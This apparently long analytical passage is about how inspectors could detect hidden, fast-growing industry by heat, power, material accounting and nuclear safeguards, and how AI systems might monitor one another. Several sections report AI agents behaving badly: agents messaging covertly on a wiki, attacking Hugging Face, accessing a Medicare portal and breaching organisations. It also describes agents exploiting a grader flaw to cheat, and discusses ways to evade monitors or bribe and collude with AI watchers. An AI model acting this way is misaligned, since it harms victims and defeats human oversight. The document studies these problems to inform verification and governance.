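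A project that grows faster gives off more heat for its size. One that doubles every month has to make each new copy in a twelfth of the time available to one that doubles every year, so it reaches 100 MW with only about 5,300 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors who can detect 100 MW could therefore find it more than three doublings earlier than the slower project, but three doublings take it only three months.

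### On the surface

If a plant spreads 100 MW of heat over one square kilometre, the ground receives an extra 100 watts per square metre. This is comparable to the sunlight the Earth's surface absorbs, which averages about 160 watts per square metre over day and night. If all the extra heat left as infrared radiation, the ground would be about 18°C warmer than its surroundings. Wind and evaporation would remove much of the heat, but the ground would still be detectably warmer on a clear night.

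The Landsat 8 and 9 satellites measure surface temperature in squares about 100 metres across, and together they pass over each place every eight days. Clouds block their view. A site's owner could also make its heat harder to detect by spreading it over land or releasing it into a river. Spread over 100 square kilometres, 100 MW of heat would warm the ground by less than 0.2°C, which is hard to tell from the effects of soil and weather. The same heat would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres of water a second by about 0.24°C. But the owner would have to lay pipes across the whole area or build a large cooling-water outlet, and ordinary photographs could reveal either.

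Inspectors also have to work out which hot places are suspicious. Smelters, cement works and power stations are all hot, and neither a thermal image nor a photograph of the roof shows what machines a plant is making. Satellite searches therefore work best alongside a register of lawful plants, so that inspectors can visit any hot place that isn't listed.

A project's electricity supply can also reveal it. A solar farm that delivers an average of 100 MW needs about 2.5 square kilometres of panels in a sunny place, and they can't be hidden under a roof. If the project buys its power instead, it depends on a utility that meters its use. Pataphor expected a secret build-up to strain the grid somewhere, but in a country that uses 50,000 MW on average, 100 MW is only 0.2 percent of the total. Grids commonly lose several percent in their wires, so national totals would not expose the project, though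 measurements at the local substation might.

A coal plant generating 100 MW burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of coal a day and emits more than 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Satellites already map sulphur dioxide from large smelters. A factory that ran entirely on electricity from elsewhere would emit far less gas.

Traffic is less revealing at this size. If each tonne of new machinery takes five tonnes of ore, fuel and other materials, building 63,000 tonnes a year requires about 29 deliveries a day by 30-tonne lorry, no more than many quarries handle. Purchases can expose a project before it produces any heat, but only if somebody recognises what the buyer is assembling. The more of its own parts and materials the project can produce, the fewer such purchases it makes.

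### Underground

Rock hides heat very well. The heat that flows through each square metre of a layer of rock is

q = k × ΔT / L,

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity, ΔT the temperature difference across the layer and L its thickness. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of microscopic replicators, gives a conductivity of 2 to 5 watts per metre per degree for common minerals in the crust. With k = 2.5, a site one kilometre down and 100°C hotter than the surface would send up 0.25 watts per square metre. That is five times the natural flow of heat from the Earth's interior, but less than a five-hundredth of the sunlight the ground absorbs. It would also take thousands of years to get there.

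The same property makes it hard for the owner to get rid of heat. Over one square kilometre, 0.25 watts per square metre is only 0.25 MW, so nearly all of a 100 MW plant's heat would stay below. A cubic kilometre of rock, which weighs about 2.7 billion tonnes, could store that heat while warming by about 1.4°C a year, or 100°C in roughly 70 years.

But the heat would have to reach the whole block, and heat spreads only about six metres through rock in a year. Boreholes ten metres apart could distribute it. A cubic kilometre would need 10,000 of them, each a kilometre long.

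Growth would also use up the rock's capacity quickly. If the plant's heat output doubled every year from 100 MW, the block would warm by 100°C in less than six years instead of 70. Ten times as much rock would last only about three years longer. An underground project can therefore hide a constant amount of industry for decades, but if it keeps growing, it soon has to release heat at the surface through water or air, where the heat is as visible as that from any other plant.

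Hiding a factory underground also takes a lot of digging. A hall covering 100,000 square metres, with a height of ten metres, would mean removing a million cubic metres of rock, or about 2.7 million tonnes. Removing it in a year takes nearly 250 lorry loads a day. The project could use some of the rock as ore, but broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so much of it would have to be hauled out. Old mines and caves would help at first, but each time the factory doubled in size, it would need as much new space as it already had.

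An underground project also needs a power source other than sunlight. Freitas's figures for natural radioactivity imply that a cubic kilometre of ordinary rock releases less than 300 watts. The natural flow of heat from below is about 50 kilowatts per square kilometre, and only a small part of that could become electricity. A geothermal plant can draw on heat stored in hot rock, but at 10 percent efficiency it would have to extract 1,000 MW of heat to generate 100 MW of electricity and discard the other 900 MW somewhere cooler. Burning coal or oil requires air and produces exhaust gases.

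A nuclear reactor is the most practical hidden power source. To generate 100 MW of electricity, it needs only two or three tonnes of fuel a year, so a supply for decades is easy to store. But it would produce about 300 MW of heat in total, warming the cubic kilometre by about 4°C a year. The owner would also have to obtain uranium and probably enrich it, and inspectors have been looking for such activity for half a century. A buried cable from the grid is simpler, but the project would then depend on an outside supplier who can measure how much power it uses.

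### In space

Herd saw no way to "monitor all of space", and a seed there might be small. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) estimated that landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years could start an industry that expands by itself. By then it would have 156 tonnes of machines, including 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed instead of 12, and faster manufacturing, it might reach 40,000 tonnes. They call their assessment very rough, and it relies on robots that nobody has built.

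One plan for lunar industry starts with machines that cannot copy themselves and that make poor materials, but gradually produce better equipment. People on Earth would operate the first robots by remote control and send up electronics until the lunar industry could make its own chips. A secret version would have to conceal its launches, radio links and chip deliveries for years. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, so inspectors would have a much better chance of examining the cargo before launch than of finding a factory afterwards.

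Artificial light might reveal a factory already built in the outer solar system. In *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, Loeb and Turner (2011) calculated that existing telescopes could see a city as bright as Tokyo out to the edge of the solar system. The city's magnitude, which is higher for fainter objects, would be about 24 at 30 astronomical units (AU), or 30 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and 26 at 100 AU. Loeb and Turner were looking for alien civilisations, but the optics would be the same for machines from Earth.

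They estimate that a telescope with an eight-metre mirror would need 500 seconds to measure the first of these precisely and 1,800 seconds for the second. The 1,800-second estimate must be too low. An object two magnitudes fainter sends about 6.3 times less light, so the same precision takes at least 3,150 seconds, and probably more than five hours against the glow of the night sky. The city would still be detectable, but searching the whole sky to that depth would be slow.

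A faint dot could be natural or artificial. Loeb and Turner propose checking for artificial light by measuring how the dot's brightness changes with its distance D from the sun. Sunlight weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the brightness of a natural object falls as 1/D⁴. Light from a lamp weakens only on the way back, so its brightness falls as 1/D².

Present sky surveys are not good enough for this test. Eldadi and Loeb (2026), in *A Framework for Applying the Loeb–Turner α-Slope Test to Archival Photometry*, tried it on archived observations of 913 objects, most of them beyond Neptune. They began with Pluto, which is known to shine by reflected sunlight. They had 22 sets of observations, each from one observatory with one colour filter, and no single set clearly gave the right answer. Combining the sets clearly gave the right answer, but only after a separate correction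 for each instrument.

Across all 913 objects, 186 sets of measurements passed every quality check. Of these, 53 matched reflected sunlight, 24 matched artificial light and 109 matched neither. All 24 that matched artificial light came from the two Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii, and Eldadi and Loeb conclude that faulty calibration probably caused the match. They expect the Rubin Observatory in Chile to provide uniform measurements of about three times as many objects during its ten-year survey. But a project that doubles in size every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, so the test could identify an object too late to give useful warning.

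Robots also don't need street lamps, and a factory that leaked a thousandth of Tokyo's light would be visible from only about a thirtieth as far away as Tokyo is. Loeb and Turner point out that an owner could hide the factory by keeping its lights underground or shielding them.

Waste heat is hard to suppress, and it stands out more on asteroids far from the Sun, which absorb less sunlight. At 30 AU, a dark asteroid ten kilometres across absorbs only about 110 MW, so a 100 MW reactor would nearly double its heat output. Near the Earth's orbit, the same asteroid absorbs about 100,000 MW, so the reactor would add only 0.1 percent. A solar-powered factory need not add any heat, because the asteroid would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Even the reactor at 30 AU would be hard to notice, because an asteroid of that size is too faint at that distance for present surveys to see.

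Industry around other stars would be much harder to detect. The telescopes Loeb and Turner consider could detect artificial light on a planet only if its night side were about as bright as its day side. Earth's day side is about 600,000 times brighter than its night side. Light from even the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, so a project that doubles in size every year would appear at less than a sixteenth of its current size. To prevent expansion around other stars, enforcers would have to stop spacecraft before they left.

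### Microscopic replicators

The fastest hypothetical form of self-replicating production would use machines smaller than a living cell. Such machines could cause "global ecophagy", popularly called grey goo, by turning the world's plants and animals into copies of themselves. Nobody has built such a machine, and Freitas thinks they are very unlikely to arise by accident. He estimates that the smallest would contain about 70 million atoms and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. If heat didn't limit them, they could convert the biosphere in a few hours.

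Freitas argues that hidden replicators could be detected by their heat. He assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, and asks how fast they could multiply without warming the Earth by more than 4°C. His abstract says they would take about 20 months to convert the world's biomass, but his table shows that this is the time for the last doubling alone. He estimates that the heat-limited phase takes about twice as long as the last doubling, which would make the total about 38 months. However, the table overstates the length of the last doubling, because it counts the heat from converting all the world's biomass when only half would be left. Correcting both errors brings the estimate back to about 19 months.

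There would be much less warning of "gray dust", airborne replicators that would use sunlight and carbon dioxide. Freitas calculates that they could block out the sun within two days of their first release. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1 percent dimming only 3.5 hours before the sun was blocked out. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators at a millionth of the concentration that causes this dimming, but that would extend the warning only to about 14 hours, because the dust doubles about every half hour.

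Freitas also estimates that existing instruments could detect replicators on the seabed once they released about 2 million MW of heat worldwide. That figure assumes that heat passes slowly through still water. Currents would carry it away faster, so the true threshold is probably higher. A single 100 MW factory on the ocean floor would be easy to miss without a sensor nearby.

Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from satellites, and eventually vast numbers of microscopic machines to inspect living cells. The computer scientist Hal Finney objected that anyone able to build this defence would have some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, whereas Freitas's replicators are less energy-efficient than green plants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with Finney in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. In the same discussion, Bradbury (2000) argued that existing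 sensors could already find very small hot spots and that infrared space telescopes could be pointed at the Earth.

These positions are partly compatible. Bradbury's sensors might find crude, hot replicators before anyone had built a microscopic defence, but Finney was worried about more efficient ones. By Freitas's figures, replicators that released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram could complete their last doubling a thousand times faster while causing the same warming, though he knew of no design that efficient. McCluskey (2000) questioned whether the heat would have to slow the replicators' spread. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas later co-wrote, held that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

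### Secret nuclear plants

Governments have had more practice searching for hidden nuclear plants than for any other forbidden industry. States without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under these safeguards, but that Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities elsewhere, which ordinary safeguards missed.

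The table shows how outsiders learned of the best-known cases. The delays are approximate, because the dates when secret work began are uncertain.

| Hidden project | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq: uranium enrichment with electromagnets | A defector, and inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | About nine years |
| Libya: centrifuges for enriching uranium | Seizure of a shipment in 2003, then Libya's own disclosure | About six years after the first purchases |
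| Syria: a reactor in the eastern desert | Israeli intelligence; Israel bombed it in 2007 | About six years |
| Iran: the Natanz enrichment plant | An exile group announced it in 2002 | About two years |
| Iran: the Fordow enrichment plant, inside a mountain | Western intelligence agencies; governments announced it in 2009 | About three years |

In each case, people or purchases provided important evidence. Finding the right place was the harder task. Once somebody had named a suspicious site, inspectors could often establish what had happened there. Baker describes how they sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium particles at all of them. In Syria, though, the IAEA did not conclude until several years after the bombing that the building had very likely been a reactor.

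According to Baker, all the weapons programmes that safeguards missed were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. A six-year delay was therefore tolerable, though only barely in Iraq's case. But those programmes did not copy their own factories. A project that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in six years.

The nuclear record may also understate how hard it is to hide other industry. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on about 100 kilowatts, a thousandth of the 100 MW in the earlier examples. Inspectors who struggled to find such a plant might find a 100 MW factory much more easily. But a factory run by machines would employ fewer people who could defect, and steel doesn't leave distinctive particles as uranium does.

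After Iraq, the IAEA gained wider access through an agreement called the Additional Protocol. Baker finds no known major failure under it, but also almost no attempt to build a secret weapons programme under it, so its record is hard to interpret. In 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states under the protocol for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The network that monitors for nuclear tests has a clearer record, having picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. Its roughly 300 stations detect sound, ground vibrations and airborne particles. Unlike a nuclear test, which is violent and sudden, a growing factory may never produce a signal that stands out from those of lawful mines and traffic.

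### Accounting for material

Inspectors at a declared nuclear plant also have to make sure that nobody is taking small amounts of material from it. They compare what should be there with what they measure. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, even when everyone is honest, because measurements have errors. A positive MUF therefore doesn't prove that there was a leak, a theft or lost material, as it would if measurements were perfect. If the error is a fixed percentage of the material passing through, a larger plant will have a larger error in kilograms.

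The standard example is the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, designed to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* puts its capacity at 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten warheads at the 8 kilograms per warhead implied by the study's figures for Japan's stockpile.

Inspectors cannot raise an alarm every time the records are off by 80 kilograms, because a gap that large would often occur by chance. If they accept false alarms 5 percent of the time, they can catch 95 percent of thefts only when the missing amount is at least about 3.3 times the typical error. At Rokkasho that would be 264 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs. To detect the loss of one bomb's worth equally reliably, they would have to reduce the error to 0.03 percent.

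*Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that an older plant at Tokai separated 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, and that the planned trials at Rokkasho alone would separate about 3.5 tonnes. A 1 percent measurement error would be 2.6 kilograms at Tokai and 35 kilograms at Rokkasho. CNIC adds that small unexplained differences each year can add up to enough plutonium for a bomb.

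Inspectors can balance the plutonium accounts more often. PNNL, an American national laboratory, reports that this was recommended after trials at Tokai. With monthly accounts at Rokkasho, the typical error in each would be about 6.7 kilograms, and a discrepancy of 22 kilograms would set off the alarm. That makes it easier to catch a single large theft. But a thief who took 5 kilograms every month would stay well below the alarm threshold and have 60 kilograms after a year. Adding up the monthly results would help only if their errors were independent. If one instrument always reads 1 percent too low, the yearly error is still 80 kilograms.

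Accounting is not enough by itself, so inspectors also use cameras and seals, and the Tokai trials led to a recommendation to monitor solutions as they moved through the plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by Miller, an earlier critic, that the IAEA should judge its accounting by whether it meets the agency's own detection goals. The agency still aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb, but no longer applies its goals everywhere.

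### Hiding inside lawful industry

A hidden project could disguise most of the traces described so far by operating inside a lawful industrial site. If a complex gives off 10,000 MW of heat and measurements have a 1 percent error, another 100 MW could go undetected. The lawful work would also explain the project's lorries, power lines and spoil heaps.

The problem gets worse if lawful industry is also doubling. Suppose it has 100 million tonnes of equipment, and inspectors can account for it to within 1 percent. A hidden project could then have a million tonnes without showing up in the totals. After seven doublings, the same 1 percent would be 128 million tonnes, more than all the equipment lawful industry had at the start.

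Whether this is dangerous depends on what makes a project unstoppable. If the project has to match the rest of industry, 1 percent is still far too little. Rapid lawful growth would then give enforcers more time, because the project would take longer to catch up, even though owners could also hide more.

If the danger begins at a fixed amount of equipment, diversion becomes harder to detect as industry grows. Suppose 5 million tonnes is enough to build a decisive arsenal. While lawful industry has 100 million tonnes, a 1 percent accounting error is only 1 million, so inspectors could detect the diversion. After three doublings, industry has 800 million tonnes and the error is 8 million, so an owner could divert enough for the arsenal within the margin of error. Nuclear inspectors have this problem at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, because a bomb takes the same amount of plutonium however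 much the plant produces. To keep the uncertainty at 1 million tonnes, inspectors would have to halve their percentage error every time the industry doubled.

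## AI systems and humans compared as monitors

Human inspectors would struggle to keep up with a lawful industry that kept doubling, but AI monitors of the kind pataphor suggested could multiply along with it. In the table comparing the two, the entries for humans draw on decades of practice, while those for AI mostly describe what such systems might do.

| | Human inspectors | AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|
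| Coverage | One site or one set of records at a time | Could read all records and sensor data at once, but need cameras or robots to examine objects |
| Speed | Days to months | Seconds to minutes for digital records |
| Cost | Pay, travel and training for each person | Expensive to develop, cheap to copy |
| Secrecy | Remember what they see | Both sides could limit what they report and then erase them |
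| Independence | Often work for a rival state | Rivals could build them jointly, but many may derive from one model |
| Trustworthiness | May take bribes, but may also refuse abusive orders | Testers can examine thousands of copies, but all copies share any hidden fault |

### Coverage, speed and cost

Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left, according to AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 10,000 or more sizeable data centres, so posting thirty inspectors at each would require at least 300,000 people. At the current pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, their salaries would total between $24 billion and $39 billion a year.

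AI inspectors might cost far less than human ones. Binder's middle estimate is that server equipment worth about $100,000 could do the work of a site's thirty inspectors. That estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that AI systems are as good at the job as people. A person or machine would still have to open any suspicious crates.

AI systems have a clearer advantage over humans in reviewing written records. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), AI agents from OpenAI used an obscure German wiki to exchange messages without permission in mid-June 2026, leaving 18,000 posts. One person spending 30 seconds on each post would need 150 hours, or about four working weeks, to read them. Many copies of an AI system could read them all in minutes while comparing them with records of chip purchases and power use.

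Speed would matter most if AI systems were designing their own successors. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asks how controlling software as capable as skilled humans would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. He describes the argument that such software could transform technology too quickly for people to deliberate about the process or supervise it. If so, human inspectors would be too slow even if there were enough of them.

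But people may remain the bottleneck if they have to investigate whatever the AI monitors find. If the monitors read a billion records a day and wrongly flag one in a million, investigators would face 1,000 false alarms every day. Harack and colleagues are also cautious about rapid warning. They judge that states could not yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies, and say only "maybe" to whether five years of serious effort would change that.

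### Inspecting a site without revealing its secrets

Daley worries that monitoring can expose a state's secrets. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. Human inspectors make the trade-off worse, because they can't forget what they have seen and often work for the other side. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspect each other. In agreements with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53 percent of cases, a body set up by the treaty inspects in 26 percent, and an existing outside body does so in 21 percent.

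An AI inspector might avoid the problem. Two rival states could jointly write a program, agree on the question it should answer, and install it on a computer inside a secret site. The program would examine everything there and report only "yes" or "no" to whether it had found a forbidden project. Both sides would then watch the computer being destroyed. Herd credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with a related idea, mutual surveillance under encryption, in which rivals could watch each other continuously but could not read most of what their monitors recorded.

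A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Weekly inspections that each gave one such answer would reveal no more than 52 bits a year, while the weights of a large AI model take up trillions. But even one bit can be valuable if it answers a question such as whether a country has more than 100 missiles, so the two sides would have to agree on every question in advance. They would also have to ensure that the program could not send hidden signals, for example by varying how long it took to answer.

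Each side would suspect the other of tampering with the computer. To reduce the risk of tampering, they could buy many identical machines, choose one at random for the inspection, and take the others apart. Harack and colleagues would rely on simpler monitoring devices and their jointly checked data centre instead of an AI inspector. They point out that computers all over the world already use modern cryptography to verify digital claims on the internet. Cryptography can show that nobody altered a recording after a camera made it, but not that the camera was pointing at the right building.

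An inspector that destroys its evidence also can't prove its findings to others. If it answers "yes" and the accused state denies the charge, other governments have only the answer of a machine that no longer exists. A positive answer would therefore have to lead to a second inspection, which the state would have to agree to beforehand. People from a body that neither side controlled would probably carry it out. Many states accept no inspection. Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, which AMC Insights (2026) considers a political choice. Inspectors who reveal less might persuade some governments to accept inspection, but wouldn't help with a government that intends to cheat.

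### Bostrom's argument for near-total surveillance

If the inspectors were cheap enough, a government could watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city with materials that anyone could get. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. He suggests that halving their number by changing people's motives might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance whether ruining civilisation would take thousands of attackers or just one. States would therefore have to stop each attacker while they were still preparing.

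Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or call the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored constantly for less than 1 percent of its economic output. For the 2019 population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was below 1 percent of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, but slightly above it at market exchange rates. He doesn't predict when the cost would fall that far.

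Nobody could run such a system without AI. If each guard worked ordinary hours and could follow ten people at once, it would take about 3.4 billion guards to watch 8 billion people around the clock. If AI programs watched instead and raised one false alarm per person per year, about 320,000 officers could handle all the false alarms, spending five minutes on each.

A dictator could use the same surveillance system to find every dissident. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Even a system on standby would be dangerous, because whoever took power later would only have to switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also argues that waiting is risky, since the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

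Bostrom suggests reducing the danger of tyranny by requiring several independent groups to give permission before the system can operate, and by letting each official see only what the task requires. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He doesn't conclude that near-total surveillance would be desirable overall.

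Faithfulness to instructions would make AI systems good inspectors, but it would also make them dangerous in the service of a bad government. Human guards and officials grow old and sometimes refuse orders, which has traditionally limited tyranny, and AI monitors would remove that limit. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions based on AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of values, and could do so for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set one up and gave it the means to defend itself.

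How far Bostrom's argument applies to self-replicating production depends on the size of the seed. If a seed fills an industrial district, enforcers can watch industrial sites and leave private homes alone. Only a seed that someone could assemble in a garage from ordinary parts would create a need to watch individuals. His surveillance system is also better suited to catching people than to catching AI systems. Bostrom argues that cameras would let the authorities see what users typed without breaking encryption, but an AI system running on its own doesn't type anything a camera could record. In Herd's 2024 scenario, the owner behind a secret project could be a government, and it may be the same government that runs the cameras. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance does little to restrain states and may make conflict between them worse.

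### Reading one another's programs

AI systems might also inspect each other directly. Salib suggested that they could maintain a pause on self-improvement by showing one another their code. But the behaviour of today's AI systems depends mostly on their weights, and researchers can explain only a small part of what these billions of numbers do. Tests can't cover every situation either, because a model that recognises 100,000 words and word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰ different prompts only ten words or fragments long. An inspector could instead learn to predict another system from its past behaviour, as people do with each other, but a system waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave might behave perfectly until it comes.

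Rice's theorem sets another limit. No general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever send an attack order. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M, ignores its result and then sends an attack order. The new program sends the order only if M finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

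Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses results like this to argue that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He also thinks a second AI system could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system would have to be one too, and would then need a supervisor of its own.

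These results apply to procedures that must give a correct answer for every program, which an inspector doesn't need to do. Inspectors can approve the programs they can prove safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Developers who want approval would then have a reason to write programs that are easy to check. Computer scientists have proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a similar proof for a large AI model, but nobody can produce one, because the model is too large and safe behaviour is too hard to define.

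Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system on finite hardware can be checked in principle, though the check might take impractically long. He objects that the result may no longer hold after the system changes. This matters less under a governance order that forbids AI systems to change themselves without permission. Rice's theorem applies to what a program does, but not to simple facts about the file that contains it. Inspectors can compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from a model's weights, and the code will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one weight. They could test one version for months, approve it, and then confirm each day that the same version was running, but this wouldn't detect a copy on a computer they hadn't found.

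Engineers may not even need to understand the AI. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as the part of a weapon that fires it. Inspectors would check only these zones. The same approach could work for an AI inspector. Even if its network was unreadable, engineers could check the small device that passed on its yes-or-no answer and make sure that nothing else got out.

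### AI systems policing one another

In Goldstein's thread, pataphor called other AI systems "our biggest protection" because they wouldn't want to be dominated either. If one system tried to outgrow the rest, the others would have a selfish reason to stop it, even if they didn't care about people. Turchin and Denkenberger list a similar arrangement, a "net of AIs as AI police", in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. It is among the few proposals they list that deal with every AI system in the world instead of making one system safe.

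Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment that suggests how this might happen. In it, 100 AI agents, all running on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 shared mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. After 57 minutes they had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to get credit for the other 34.

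Nine of the agents cheated willingly, and five more joined them after hesitating. Some of those that hesitated had seen false proofs being accepted and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Another 24 refused and raised the alarm by sending bug reports to the organisers or posting public warnings. Their protests had no effect, because nobody was reading the bug reports at the time and the agents could not remove false proofs or punish cheats. The remaining 62 never noticed the cheating because the cheats worked so fast.

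This result is encouraging for AI police in one respect, since copies of one model turned against each other without human prompting. But the agents were competing over mathematics, and a system hiding a factory wouldn't post its method in a shared library. The result also suggests that AI police would need either the power to act or a person paying attention to them. DeepMind's researchers recommend communication channels that people can audit and penalties that increase with each offence.

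Watchers derived from the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that a conspirator has to approach ten watchers, each with a 24 percent chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least one reports it is 94 percent if they decide independently, but only 24 percent if all ten always make the same choice. Rival developers could reduce this problem by building watchers from different models and training data, though companies often train on much the same text. Clark mentions the same weakness in Forethought's plan to put an identical AI guardian on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system.

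A conspirator could also bribe a watcher. In a governance order with 100 equal members, each has 1 percent of the total power. If a member discovered a secret project with a 10 percent chance of success, the conspirator might offer it 20 percent of the total power for its silence. That offer is worth 2 percent on average, so a member that cared only about its expected share would accept, unless it feared punishment or thought the conspirator would break its promise.

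Such promises could be easier to believe if AI systems could read each other's code. Game theorists have shown that programs with this ability can cooperate where ordinary players would betray each other. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that cryptography and better ways of verifying neural networks could allow future AI systems to cooperate very widely, and warns that this might be very bad. If AI systems could prove to inspectors that they were keeping the rules, they might use the same methods to prove to fellow conspirators that they would share the gains.

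If a secret project keeps improving, AI monitors that don't improve may eventually be unable to interpret the project's activity. But letting them improve would create an exception to the ban, which a monitor could use to expand. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss an "AI Nanny" that would prevent dangerous AI without improving itself. They cite the researcher Kaj Sotala's argument that even an AI system that doesn't improve itself could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it were good enough at designing weapons or political strategy. A monitor that doesn't improve itself could therefore be strong enough for the job, but also dangerous.

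Monitors can sometimes be less capable than the systems they watch. A weaker system can measure heat or count chips without understanding a stronger system's plans, and in a group of 100, 99 members can pool their information about the other one. This works best while a project still depends on equipment that others can observe. Monitors would have much less evidence of self-improvement on hidden computers.

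### How quickly people noticed incidents in 2026

Several AI systems acted outside their permissions in 2026, which gives some evidence of how long detection takes in practice.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Nine days from the start until OpenAI traced it |
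| OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI knew of it in August | Between six and eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | At most about four months |

Anthropic's delay is counted up to when it told the public, so its staff may have noticed much earlier. Clark reports that the agents' activity on the German wiki plummeted a day after OpenAI found out, probably because OpenAI intervened. That was a quick response, but there were already thousands of posts.

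Similar delays would let a fast-growing project expand far more than a slow one, although none of these incidents was an attempt at physical expansion. In nine days, a project that doubles every year grows by less than 2 percent, while one that doubles every week becomes about 2.4 times as large. Over the six to eleven weeks of the Medicare case, the yearly project would grow by at most about 16 percent, and the weekly one would become between 64 and about 2,000 times as large.

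The average delay for all such activity is probably longer, because incidents that nobody has discovered don't appear in the table. The companies running these agents could also examine their own records. An owner who had ordered a secret project would have no reason to look for it or report it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A hidden factory that bought its materials legally and harmed nobody while it grew would have no victim to report it.

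## Why a sudden gain by one party is feared

A hidden project is a lasting danger only if it gives its owner something others cannot take back once they find out. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources that would let its holder dominate the world. The holder must be able to overcome all its opponents together, not just each one separately.

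### From a lead in software to a lead in weapons

A lead in software alone is easy to lose, because rivals can copy a model or rediscover the methods behind it. The party ahead would have to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage before rivals caught up. It could use its better AI system to break into rivals' computers and slow their work, or to design robots and run factories until a few months' lead in software had become a larger stock of machines.

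Those machines could then make weapons. Binder's growth estimates rely on the kind of data found in input-output tables. Binder notes that war planners funded the economist Wassily Leontief's work on these tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to arms. An automated economy would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers, so even a country with a small population could become a great military power. If production doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival has four times the output. With Binder's slower doubling time of 1.2 years, it has about three times as much. The ratio stays the same as long as both countries grow at the same rate.

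Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that a party with twice its rival's output would be 30 years ahead in technology, which is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But a larger economy is not necessarily more technologically advanced. India's economy is several times larger than Switzerland's without being decades more advanced.

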